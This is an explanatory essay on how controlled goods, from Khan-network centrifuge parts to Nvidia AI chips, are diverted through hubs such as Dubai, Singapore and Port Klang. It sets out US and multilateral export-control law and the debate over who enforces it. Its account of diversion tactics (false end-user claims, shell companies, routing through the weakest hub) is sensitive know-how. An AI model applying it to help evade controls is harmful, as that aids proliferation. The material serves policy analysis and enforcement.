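# Transshipment hubs and the enforcement of export controls, from the Khan network to AI chips

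## How controlled goods pass through third countries

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission, usually a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Governments control weapons and also dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, vacuum pumps and fast computer chips. Groups of exporting states, called supplier regimes, agree on many of the control lists, and each member decides which licences to grant. A buyer who expects a refusal can try to order through a third country whose authorities cannot or will not stop the goods from moving on. Much of this trade runs through transshipment hubs, which are ports and trading centres that handle large volumes of goods bound for other places. Dubai, Singapore and Malaysia's Port Klang are among the busiest.

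The best-known nuclear case concerns gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A gas centrifuge is a tall, thin cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas fast enough to push the heavier molecules towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine separates very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent and a bomb needs about 90 per cent, but the same machines can produce both. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs home and led Pakistan's enrichment programme. A network of engineers and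 businessmen around him later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, partly through Dubai and Malaysia.

The current case concerns AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's H100 that are designed to train and run large AI models. Each chip performs many simple calculations at once, and developers link thousands of chips to train one large model. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sales of the most advanced of these chips to China, arguing that they would help China modernise its armed forces, design weapons and run mass surveillance. It has since tightened the terms at times and loosened them at others. Chips have still reached China without permission, some through companies in Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

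### One shipment, step by step

An American manufacturer might sell an American distributor a crate of precision pressure gauges, of a kind that both chip factories and centrifuge plants use. The distributor then sells the gauges to a trading company in a hub, which sells them to a final user in a country where the United States would not have allowed them to go.

The first sale stays inside the United States, so nobody needs an export licence. The manufacturer should still tell the distributor how the gauges are classified on the Commerce Control List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps that list and administers and enforces most US controls on dual-use goods. Only American authorities can inspect the crate at this stage.

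As the exporter, the distributor must work out whether the gauges need a licence for their destination. If they do, it must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), naming the end user (whoever will use the goods) and the end use. The distributor or its forwarding agent then files the shipment's details in the Automated Export System, which sends export data electronically to US customs. The carrier issues a bill of lading, which BIS's *Definitions of Terms* describes as both the contract of carriage and the receipt for the goods. US customs officers can open the crate at any time before it leaves.

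The destination the distributor has declared now matters a great deal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, which sets the reach of the US rules, goods that only pass through a country on the way to another count as an export to the final destination. The bureau's *BIS "Best Practices" for Industry to Guard Against Unlawful Diversion* (2012) gives the example of goods sent from the United States to France that change ships in Britain, which count as an export to France. Moving goods through an intermediate country in this way is called transshipment, and it is usually lawful. Dockers unload the goods, typically into a bonded warehouse or a free trade zone, and load them again without the goods clearing customs. In a free trade zone, firms can land, store, repack and send on goods without paying import duty and with fewer customs formalities.

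The trading company falsely names itself, or a plausible local factory, as the end user. Had it declared the real user, that name would have appeared on the licence application to BIS. The distributor may be part of the scheme or may believe what the customer has written.

Once the crate is in the hub, the trading company sends it to another country, which is called a re-export. American rules cover US-origin items wherever they are, so even a trader with no American staff, owners or offices may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, as the bureau's *What is a reexport?* warns sellers outside the United States. A sale within the hub can also need a licence, because the rules cover a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The trader must also obey the hub's own law, which may require a separate permit. The trader makes out a new invoice and gets a new bill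 of lading, neither of which has to mention the American distributor. The hub's customs officers can open the crate, but American officials need the local government's permission to carry out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the goods are where, and with whom, the exporter said they would be.

At the last port, the importer files a declaration, and local customs may inspect the goods. Neither step is likely to stop the shipment, since the government there may want the goods or may even be the buyer.

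This crate has been diverted. Diversion is the movement of a controlled good to a user, use or country that its authorization does not cover. It cannot be identified from the route alone. Another trader could legally buy the same gauges for stock, keep them in the same warehouse and resell them to a chip factory in a third country, if that sale needed no licence or had one. Distributors and wholesalers make their living from this kind of resale.

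Remote access lets a customer in one country use chips in another over a network. The access itself moves no goods, so customs has no shipment to inspect. Under US regulations as of April 2026, a physical item is exported or re-exported only when it is actually shipped. A Chinese company that rents time on chips in a Malaysian data centre therefore does not re-export them by that act alone. Other rules or the terms of a licence may still limit what the company does with the chips.

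A sale can be unlawful even if the good is not on a control list. A catch-all control requires a licence for an unlisted good when the exporter knows or suspects a prohibited end use, such as work on nuclear weapons. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness that such a use is highly probable, and allows investigators to infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. A seller who deliberately avoids asking about the end use can therefore still be liable, but a prosecutor has to prove that the avoidance was deliberate.

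### Why hubs attract diverters

The first attraction of these hubs is the volume of cargo they handle, which ports measure in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), the size of a standard twenty-foot container. Singapore handled a record 44.66 million TEU in 2025, according to the port authority's statement *Singapore Posts Record Port Performance in 2025*. That is about 122,000 TEU a day, so customs officers would have to open more than 1,200 TEU of containers every day to inspect just 1 per cent. Port Klang also had a record year, with 15.14 million TEU, of which 8.41 million, or 56 per cent, was transshipment, as Malay Mail (2026) reported from a speech by the transport minister. Dubai's main port, Jebel Ali, handled about 15.55 million TEU, according to The Maritime Standard's *DP World reports record financial results for 2025*.

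The figure for Jebel Ali is out of date because the Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz. Semafor's *Hormuz closure dents DP World earnings* (2026) put the port's traffic in the second quarter of 2026 at 374,000 TEU, down 86 per cent from the previous quarter. DP World, the port's operator, sent cargo overland from other harbours. Albarakati's *Gulf's biggest port Jebel Ali waits for the war to end* (2026) reported that in early September the company was spending $100 million a month to keep Jebel Ali ready for a recovery. Azad Isho (2026) reported in the Emirati newspaper *Emarat Al Youm* that by November DP World had moved a million containers between Jebel Ali and the UAE's east coast, and nine shipping lines in Asia had shown interest in returning.

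The country's trade by value did not fall when the port's traffic did. Dubai Media Office's *UAE non-oil foreign trade approaches AED2 Trillion in H1 2026* reports AED 1.937 trillion for the first half of the year, up 13.1 per cent. Gold accounts for the growth, and without it the total is roughly level across the two years. Still, trade held level while the port was nearly idle, which suggests that container counts are a poor guide to where valuable goods go, since small, costly items such as chips can travel by air.

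Inspection is light partly because the volume is high and partly because hubs compete on speed. Trucks normally get in and out of Jebel Ali in about 27 minutes, Semafor reported, while at the substitute ports they queued for as long as 12 hours. The BIS booklet's list of obstacles to enforcement includes the difficulty of searching and seizing goods without slowing legitimate trade, and a "misperception" that transshipment controls are bad for business. The word "misperception" seems too dismissive, because a port that opens many boxes is slower than a neighbour that opens few. This puts the hub at a disadvantage, while most of the security benefit goes to other countries.

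Registering a company is also easy. A diverter needs a buyer whose name will not raise suspicion, and can use a shell company, which is a registered firm with little or no staff, premises or business of its own. In many trading centres, service firms sell shell companies an address, file their annual returns and arrange small shipments. If a supplier becomes suspicious of one shell company, the diverter can set up another.

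The last attraction, and probably the hardest to remove, is the volume of lawful re-exports. They made up 61.5 per cent of Singapore's S$739.4 billion of merchandise exports in 2025, according to the Government of Singapore's *Main Indicators of the Singapore Economy*. The UAE's re-exports were worth AED 830.2 billion, about $226 billion, in the same year, according to EnterpriseAM's *Non-oil trade hits AED 3.8 tn record*. Trade with China is just as ordinary. China was the largest trading partner of DIEZ, an authority that runs several of Dubai's economic zones, accounting for 28.7 per cent of its trade in 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *DIEZ records landmark Dubai non-oil trade reaching AED 491 billion in 2025*.

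The usual warning signs are less useful in a transshipment hub. BIS tells exporters to be wary when a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination, when a product does not fit the buyer's line of business (such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers), or when the customer declines routine installation and training. Such orders stand out in a country that mostly buys for its own use, but in a hub thousands of honest wholesalers buy goods only to resell them. Even when suppliers notice a suspicious order, refusing it may not prevent the sale. One company told BIS that rejected buyers try its other branches, and then one forwarder after another, until somebody takes the order.

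### Making a rule and enforcing it abroad

The story of the crate shows no gap in the American rules, which covered the gauges in the distributor's warehouse, in the free trade zone and on the last ship. But the United States had no officer with the right to open the crate after it left the country.

International law treats the power to make rules for conduct abroad as separate from the power to enforce them there. Kamminga's encyclopedia entry *Extraterritoriality* (2020) defines extraterritorial jurisdiction as a state's competence to make, apply and enforce rules for persons, property or events beyond its territory. The power to make rules is fairly broad. A state needs a "genuine connection" with what it regulates, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains, and the traditional grounds include effects on its territory, the nationality of the person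 who acts and the protection of the state itself. The origin of a good is not among these grounds, so a government that claims authority over a good because of where it was made needs another basis, most naturally its own security.

Enforcement is tied much more closely to territory. In the classic *Lotus* judgment of 1927, on Turkey's prosecution of a French ship's officer after a collision on the high seas, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. The state may, however, apply its law at home to acts committed abroad. American law enforcement works within the same limit and needs the acquiescence, consent or preferably the help of another country's authorities to conduct criminal investigations there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial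 Application of American Criminal Law* (2016). The BIS regulations provide for investigations and checks abroad, but officials are to act consistently with the host country's laws as far as possible.

The exporting state can still act at home by prosecuting its own distributor, or a foreign trader who visits or whom another government extradites. However, *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction over Dual-Use Nuclear Commodity Smuggling and International Law* distinguishes a court's power over a person who stands before it from the state's power to make rules for what that person did abroad, so custody does not settle whether the state's law applies. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which bars others from sending it controlled goods without a licence. These measures can punish a diverter or deter the next one, but only someone with authority in the hub can stop a crate that is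 already there. The hub's government may have no law that covers the goods and little reason to look for them. Who should enforce export controls once goods have left the country that controls them, and with what powers?

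## The case for common rules enforced by each state

One option is distributed enforcement, in which states agree on what to control and each then grants licences, inspects cargo and prosecutes offenders on its own territory and under its own law. Most export controls already work this way.

### The two main supplier regimes

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975, a year after India tested a nuclear device and showed that a country could turn technology supplied for peaceful use into a bomb. According to the group's latest account of itself, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), it has 48 participating governments and keeps two control lists. The Trigger List covers items made specially for nuclear use, including enrichment equipment. Members should sell these to a country without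 nuclear weapons only if the IAEA, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, can inspect all of that country's nuclear activities. The other list covers dual-use goods. Members added it in 1992, after Iraq had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build items on the Trigger List.

Suppose a German firm wants to sell dual-use pressure gauges to a trader in Dubai, and the German licensing office refuses. Germany notifies the other 47 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If the trader then tries a Japanese firm, Japan is not supposed to approve the sale without first consulting Germany, according to the group's answers to common questions. Japan may still approve it afterwards. The group takes no collective decisions on licences, and its guidelines have legal force only where a government has written them into national law.

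The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a much wider range of dual-use goods. It started work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its rules are less demanding than those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which expects members to consult before licensing a sale that another member has refused. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), each transfer is the "sole responsibility" of the state that decides on it, and one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. A member that approves a sale essentially identical to one that another member has refused in the past three years must tell the rest, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, so they may learn of the sale after the goods have shipped. This duty applies only to goods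 on the two more sensitive lists.

Both groups decide by consensus, so any member can block a change to the lists. Neither has its own inspectors or a scale of penalties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no secretariat or general budget, so Japan's mission in Vienna circulates the papers, the United States runs the information-sharing system and Germany hosts the website. Licensing and enforcement officials from the member states meet to compare their methods. If one member grants licences carelessly, the others can do little more than object.

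The membership lists matter more for hubs. The UAE, Malaysia, Singapore and Pakistan were not members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group while Khan's network was trading, and they are not members now. Any state may declare that it will follow the group's guidelines without joining, as Pakistan did in 2016 and the UAE did in 2022. Malaysia and Singapore have not done so. The group does not verify these declarations, and they bring no rights or privileges. A licensing officer in Dubai could therefore follow the guidelines and still not know that Germany had just refused the same trader, unless Germany told the UAE directly. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members, and none of the four countries is among them.

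Membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group would not by itself have stopped Khan, who also bought from firms in member states. But hubs could in principle join, because the group considers whether a candidate can supply listed goods, including goods in transit. Each new member, however, could also veto decisions. The European Leadership Network (2023), a security think tank, notes that many states outside the group can export sensitive goods, but that admitting them would make consensus harder to reach.

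### A duty on every state

The regimes' commitments apply only to governments that accept them. In April 2004, less than three months after Khan confessed on television, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which obliges every state to have "appropriate effective" controls on the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. Each state must also control the financing and transport of such trade, establish end-user controls, and set and enforce civil or criminal penalties. A state that hosts a transshipment hub can therefore no longer disclaim responsibility for centrifuge parts that pass through its free trade zone.

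The resolution's effect depends largely on how each government interprets "appropriate effective". As the WTO notes, neither the resolution nor the committee that follows it up requires states to adopt any particular control list. The resolution also barely covers AI chips. A government that let a crate of H100s go on to China would probably breach it only if the chips were going to a programme for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The resolution does not apply to general military modernisation, one of the main American worries.

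All 15 members of the Security Council sit on the 1540 Committee. It collects reports from governments and helps match states that want assistance with states that offer it. The committee says that in 2022 it met formally twice and informally five times, and took part in 29 outreach events. It cannot search a warehouse or fine a government that does nothing. In March 2026 the United States, as that month's Council president, had to give the committee's annual briefing because the Council had not yet appointed chairs for the year, according to *1540er* (2026), a newsletter of the UN disarmament office (UNODA).

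The 1540 Committee also reviews how far states have carried out the resolution. Its 2016 review, sent to the Council with the *Letter dated 9 December 2016 from the Chair* (2016), found that states had adopted more measures but that many still had gaps in their export controls. The latest review, completed in 2022, again found progress and gaps, and the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032. Another review is due in 2027. Some of the basic work is very recent, such as the committee's first voluntary guide to national export controls, which was among the milestones in the March 2026 briefing, more than twenty years after the resolution. Such reviews can establish whether a country has a transshipment law more easily than whether officials at its ports apply it.

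### Why leave enforcement to each state

States have limited police power abroad, so any seizure in a hub depends on the hub's own officers. These officers also have practical advantages, since they can visit the trader's registered address, demand its bank and customs records, and question the forwarder while the goods are still in the warehouse. The Nuclear Suppliers Group calls export control a "sovereign obligation" of each party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and so treats the territorial state's power as a duty as well as a right. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but it does not show that the hub's officers will use their powers or that nobody else should also act.

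Supporters add that governments enforce a rule more willingly if they helped to make it, or at least accept the body that did. In May 2024, after meeting US Treasury officials about sanctions on Iran, Malaysia's home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, said that Malaysia recognises only sanctions imposed by the UN Security Council. In a June 2026 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta argue that controls serving one state's strategic interests weaken the legitimacy of all export controls. The regimes' controls, they say, are based on shared security reasons and do not single out a country. They note that India and Mexico, which once suspected the regimes of keeping advanced technology from them, later sought and gained membership.

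That history is encouraging, but it does not show that either country stopped more illicit goods after joining. The claim that participation improves compliance also counts against the present system, because the hubs did not help write its rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group acknowledges that outsiders have complained about requirements set without them. Even Resolution 1540 began as an American initiative, which George W. Bush announced to the General Assembly in September 2003. According to SIPRI's *Appendix 11A*, the United States then negotiated the text within a small group, which dismayed other UN members. If the claim is right, the hubs need to join the regimes, which have been slow to admit them.

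The last argument for common rules is that a shared system outlasts any one country's policy, and recent American policy gives this some support. Bromley and Maletta write that the Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in trade talks with China, and that the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025. A hub that had based its enforcement on what Washington wanted would have had to keep adjusting. Wassenaar's members kept meeting, and in December 2025 they agreed on changes to the control list entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites.

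### Russia's veto

No single government controls Wassenaar, but any member can block changes to its control list because they require consensus. Russia, a member from the beginning, has used this rule to keep new technologies off the list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bromley and Maletta report that it has done the same in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime. SIPRI describes continuing incremental updates to the Wassenaar list, and the changes of December 2025 were also incremental. But Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals, mostly for emerging technologies, where a control list is most likely to be out of date.

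Other members have worked around Russia. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national control lists, according to *EU updates dual-use control list* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. In 2025 the EU added controls on quantum technology, semiconductor manufacturing and testing equipment, and some kinds of 3D printing to its common list. This took some effort because EU law gives the Commission little scope to add controls that the regimes have not agreed, as Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026) explains.

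Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disagree about how freely governments can set their own export controls. *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the Netherlands and Japan cannot control goods that are not on the Wassenaar list. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a fuller CSIS study of the laws, concludes that American allies can generally impose some chip controls beyond the regimes' lists. The Dutch national list suggests the fuller study is right, at least for the Netherlands.

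The workaround has preserved much of the substance, and Wassenaar helped, since members had discussed the new controls there before adopting them at home. But a dozen national lists are harder for exporters to follow than one. Many countries outside the regimes model their own lists on the regimes' lists, and a hub that copies Wassenaar's will miss the blocked items unless it also checks other lists. American chip controls have the same problem, since under Joe Biden they often went beyond what the regimes had agreed. A government can apply the Wassenaar list in full and still have no rule of its own against re-exporting a chip that the United States controls.

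### Proposals for a chip regime

Several authors therefore want a new group for chips. CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* made the case after the first American controls. More recently, Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* proposed a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The group would start with the machines that make chips and might later cover the whole supply chain. To show what goes wrong without such a group, the paper cites a 2023 deal between Washington and the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict certain lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Netherlands did not extend its licensing to some older models until September 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled them in the meantime.

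The plan relies on two bills that a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced in April 2026. The STRIDE Act would require the State Department to seek common controls with allies. The MATCH Act would apply American jurisdiction to equipment exports from allies that had not aligned their controls within 240 days. Members that joined a club under that threat would not have freely agreed to its rules, and the Dutch cabinet has objected to the MATCH Act as an infringement of sovereignty.

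None of the six proposed members is one of the hubs through which AI chips have reached China. This may not matter much for lithography machines, since very few companies make them and each machine goes to a factory the seller knows. But AI chips are small and numerous, and they pass through distributors and server makers. A regime to stop their diversion would need Singapore, Malaysia and the UAE as members, or at least as partners.

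*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer to what the hubs might accept. It would copy Wassenaar's structure for AI chips. A council under the G7, the OECD or the UN would set the rules, including limits on how many chips a buyer could have, while countries would "retain enforcement authority" and issue the licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would grow out of existing export controls. Its options include a registry of numbered chips and hardware that can confirm a chip's location. A registry would help a customs officer in Port Klang more than another control list, because the officer could look up a chip's serial number and see who was supposed to have it.

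*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a more centralised design. Under this draft treaty, members could sell or transfer an AI chip only if a central technical body had authorised the transfer and was tracking the chip. This would remove the national discretion that lets one member approve what another has refused. Governments would also have to give up a power they have kept in every current regime, and the treaty would still depend on them to carry out its decisions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that it looks difficult to protect shared chip controls against a country that later decides to break the agreement.

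Countries also have to want to stay in the regime. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that an allied regime will last only if the United States acknowledges the uneven economic costs of its controls and offsets them. Park's argument is about allies, but it applies at least as strongly to hubs, which bear the costs of strict inspection.

### The weakest hub

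Suppose three hypothetical hubs stop 60, 40 and 5 per cent of the illicit shipments that pass through them. The average rate is 35 per cent, so if smugglers spread 100 shipments evenly across the hubs, officers would seize about 35. But a smuggler who knows the rates and can use any hub will send all 100 through the third, where officers will seize about five. Raising the first hub's rate from 60 to 90 per cent would lift the average to 45 per cent but leave seizures at about five, because a smuggler with a free choice faces only the lowest rate.

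Real smugglers have less choice than this, because they may not know the seizure rates and have contacts only in some places. Suppose they send 20 shipments through the strictest hub, 30 through the middle one and 50 through the weakest. Officers then seize between 26 and 27, and raising the strictest hub's seizure rate from 60 to 90 per cent adds six more, so good enforcement in one place is not always wasted. Strict enforcement can also help when weaker hubs cost more to use, but the difference has to be large. If a shipment is worth $1 million on arrival and nothing once seized, sending it through the 5 per cent hub instead of the 40 per cent hub is worth an extra $350,000 on average. The weakest hub remains the best choice unless it costs at least that much more to use.

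This is a serious objection to distributed enforcement, because no member of a regime can make another do better. Supporters reply that, by the same arithmetic, help should go to the weakest hub. If the risk at the third hub rises from 5 to 35 per cent, a smuggler who can choose any hub faces seven times the risk, which no improvement at the other two could achieve. Above 40 per cent there is no further gain, because the middle hub becomes the weakest, and help then has to go there.

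Some of this help already exists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group revised its guidance in 2017 on outreach to non-members, including transit and transshipment countries. Botswana and South Africa held a joint exercise on export and border controls in November 2025, according to the 1540 Committee's *What's New?* page. Information may be more useful than training, because a customs service that cannot open even 1 per cent of its containers needs to know which ones to open. The names of buyers whom other governments have refused would be a good start. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group already exchange those names. Sharing them with the hubs would cost little money, though members would worry that leaks would warn diverters to switch to a new shell company.

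Help of this kind works when a government wants to stop the goods but cannot. CSIS's study of allied laws lists willingness to act alongside enforcement capacity, and a trading centre can have plenty of capacity without the willingness. The hub with the weakest controls attracts business because of them, so it may not welcome help in tightening them. The common rules do put some pressure on such hubs. Since 2005 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has made effective export controls in the receiving country a condition for supplying nuclear equipment, and a factor for members to consider when they license dual-use goods. In theory, this should make it harder for a lax hub to buy. But each member judges the hub's controls for itself, and a trader refused by one supplier can try another in a less demanding country.

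## The case for US enforcement that follows the goods

The exporting country can also enforce its own rules wherever the goods go. Under centralized US enforcement, American agencies apply American law to a trader in Port Klang much as they would to one in Chicago, so the trader gains no legal advantage by choosing a lax hub. This works only if the law still covers the goods after several sales and some reassembly. AI chips require an unusually broad rule because most of them are made in Taiwan.

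### How the law stays attached to a chip

American export regulations can cover a good abroad because of its origin, its contents or the technology used to make it. Origin is the simplest test, and it kept the American-made pressure gauges under US rules as they passed through the hub.

A good made elsewhere comes under the regulations if it contains enough controlled American parts. The threshold, known as de minimis, is 25 per cent of the good's value for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned ones, such as Iran and North Korea. Parts count only if they would themselves need a licence for the destination. If a Malaysian firm builds a $300,000 machine with $60,000 of such parts, the share is 20 per cent. Under this test, the firm can sell the machine to China without asking BIS, but not to Iran.

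An Nvidia chip could fall outside both tests, because TSMC makes it in Taiwan and the finished chip may contain no American parts. The foreign direct product rule closes this gap by covering some foreign-made goods whose makers used American technology or equipment. BIS wrote a version for AI chips in October 2022. It applies if the chip or server is on the control list for advanced computing and was made either with specified American technology or software or in a plant whose major equipment came from such technology. Nvidia designs its chips in California and TSMC's plants use American machines, so the chip qualifies on both grounds. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei had probably made even its own Ascend chips with technology that the rule covers.

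The rule first applied to chips bound for China and now applies to every destination, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Jurisdiction gives BIS the power to require a licence, but not every sale needs one, and separate rules determine where BIS requires it.

### One chip from Taiwan to China

Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia sells it to a Malaysian-owned server maker. The server maker builds it into a server and sells the server to a trading company in Kuala Lumpur, which resells it to a buyer in Shenzhen. Since 19 November 2026, the licensing rules for such a chain of sales have come largely from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

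TSMC needs no licence to hand the finished chip to Nvidia in Taiwan, which is not among the destinations that require one.

Since 19 November, the sale to the Malaysian server maker has needed a licence, unless it fits an exception for manufacturing that BIS has kept. Before then, Nvidia needed a licence only if it knew that the chip was going on to China. An American server maker such as Dell could receive the same chip in Malaysia without a licence, provided the seller reported the shipment.

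The server's sale to the trading company takes place within Malaysia, but it now needs an American licence too, and the server maker breaks the law if it sells without one. Assembling the server in Malaysia does not exempt it, because the foreign direct product rule covers servers that contain these chips as well as the chips themselves.

The last sale is a re-export to China, and such re-exports have needed a licence since October 2022. The trading company breaks the law if it ships without one, and it is unlikely to get one because BIS reviews these applications with a presumption of denial. The buyer in Shenzhen also breaks the law if it knows how the server reached it, because the regulations forbid anyone to buy or use goods while knowing of a violation. Nvidia and the server maker are liable for this sale only if they knew of it or helped. BIS can fine a company for its own unlicensed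 shipment without proving intent, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully.

The new rule mainly moves the first offence earlier. Until November the chip could travel lawfully to the trading company, and the only clear offence came when the server left Malaysia, where no American officer could stop it. Now someone has to name the Malaysian buyer to BIS before the chip leaves Taiwan. The buyer can still lie about what it will do with the chip, but BIS can examine the buyer before the chip ships.

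### Which destinations need a licence

The rules have changed several times since 2022, and the three hubs have not always had the same treatment.

| Destination | October 2022 | October 2023 | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence, with easier terms for some chips shipped from the United States |
| UAE | None | Licence | Licence, with a national cap | Licence |
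| Singapore and Malaysia | None | None | Licence, with a national cap | Licence, except for companies with US headquarters |

The October 2022 rule covered China but not the hubs. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to countries in three existing groups, with exceptions for some close partners. BIS had drawn up those groups for other purposes. D:1 reflects national security concerns, D:4 reflects concerns about missile technology, and D:5 lists countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The UAE is in D:4, so chips sent there now needed a licence. Singapore and Malaysia are in none of the three groups, so their companies could still buy chips without one.

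The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have closed that gap. The Biden administration issued it in its last week. It required a licence to export advanced chips to every country except 18 close partners, continued to bar China and other embargoed countries, and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. It also controlled the weights of some advanced AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It took another eighteen months to formally rescind it, and Morrison Foerster note that companies could not be sure during that time which parts still held.

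The November 2026 rule ended that uncertainty. It rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, restores the licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and extends it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of their diversion risk. The exemption for companies with American headquarters applies only to those five countries. On its face, the rule therefore requires an American cloud company to get a licence to install chips in Abu Dhabi but not in Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres.

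### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company can get around a rule based on destinations by opening an office in Singapore and buying chips there. Since October 2023, BIS has therefore also required a licence to supply chips anywhere to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS usually refuses these applications.

Until last month, such a company could still rent the chips. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November rule keeps that view but controls the chips themselves. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. A data centre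 that later takes on such a customer also needs one.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Operators cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer across several sites, because BIS counts data centres that share workloads together. They cannot rely on the de minimis threshold either. Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use.

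A company on the Entity List can also set up a subsidiary under a new name, and the subsidiary is not automatically listed. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list's restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. It suspended this affiliates rule for a year that November, after a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs it to 10 January 2027. The gap matters less for AI chips, because a Malaysian subsidiary with a Chinese parent needs a licence for them anyway. It matters more for the many less advanced goods that have no such rule based on where the parent is headquartered.

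### What China may buy directly

By the time BIS was closing routes through third countries, it had already opened a direct one to China. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, it reviews applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders. Shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what its seller has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

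These terms apply only to exports from the United States. A re-export from Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, so a buyer in Shenzhen might lawfully receive an H200 from California but not an identical one from Kuala Lumpur. Security can explain part of the difference, since the laboratory tests take place in the United States. Revenue is another part, since routing the chips through American territory let the government collect a 25 per cent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

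Few chips have taken this route. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, after China began issuing its own import licences, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The decision was Nvidia's and did not change the licensing terms, so AMD or another seller could still apply.

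### Why a firm with no American office might obey

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each wilful violation. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. An unlicensed $10 million server sale could therefore bring a $20 million fine without a criminal trial.

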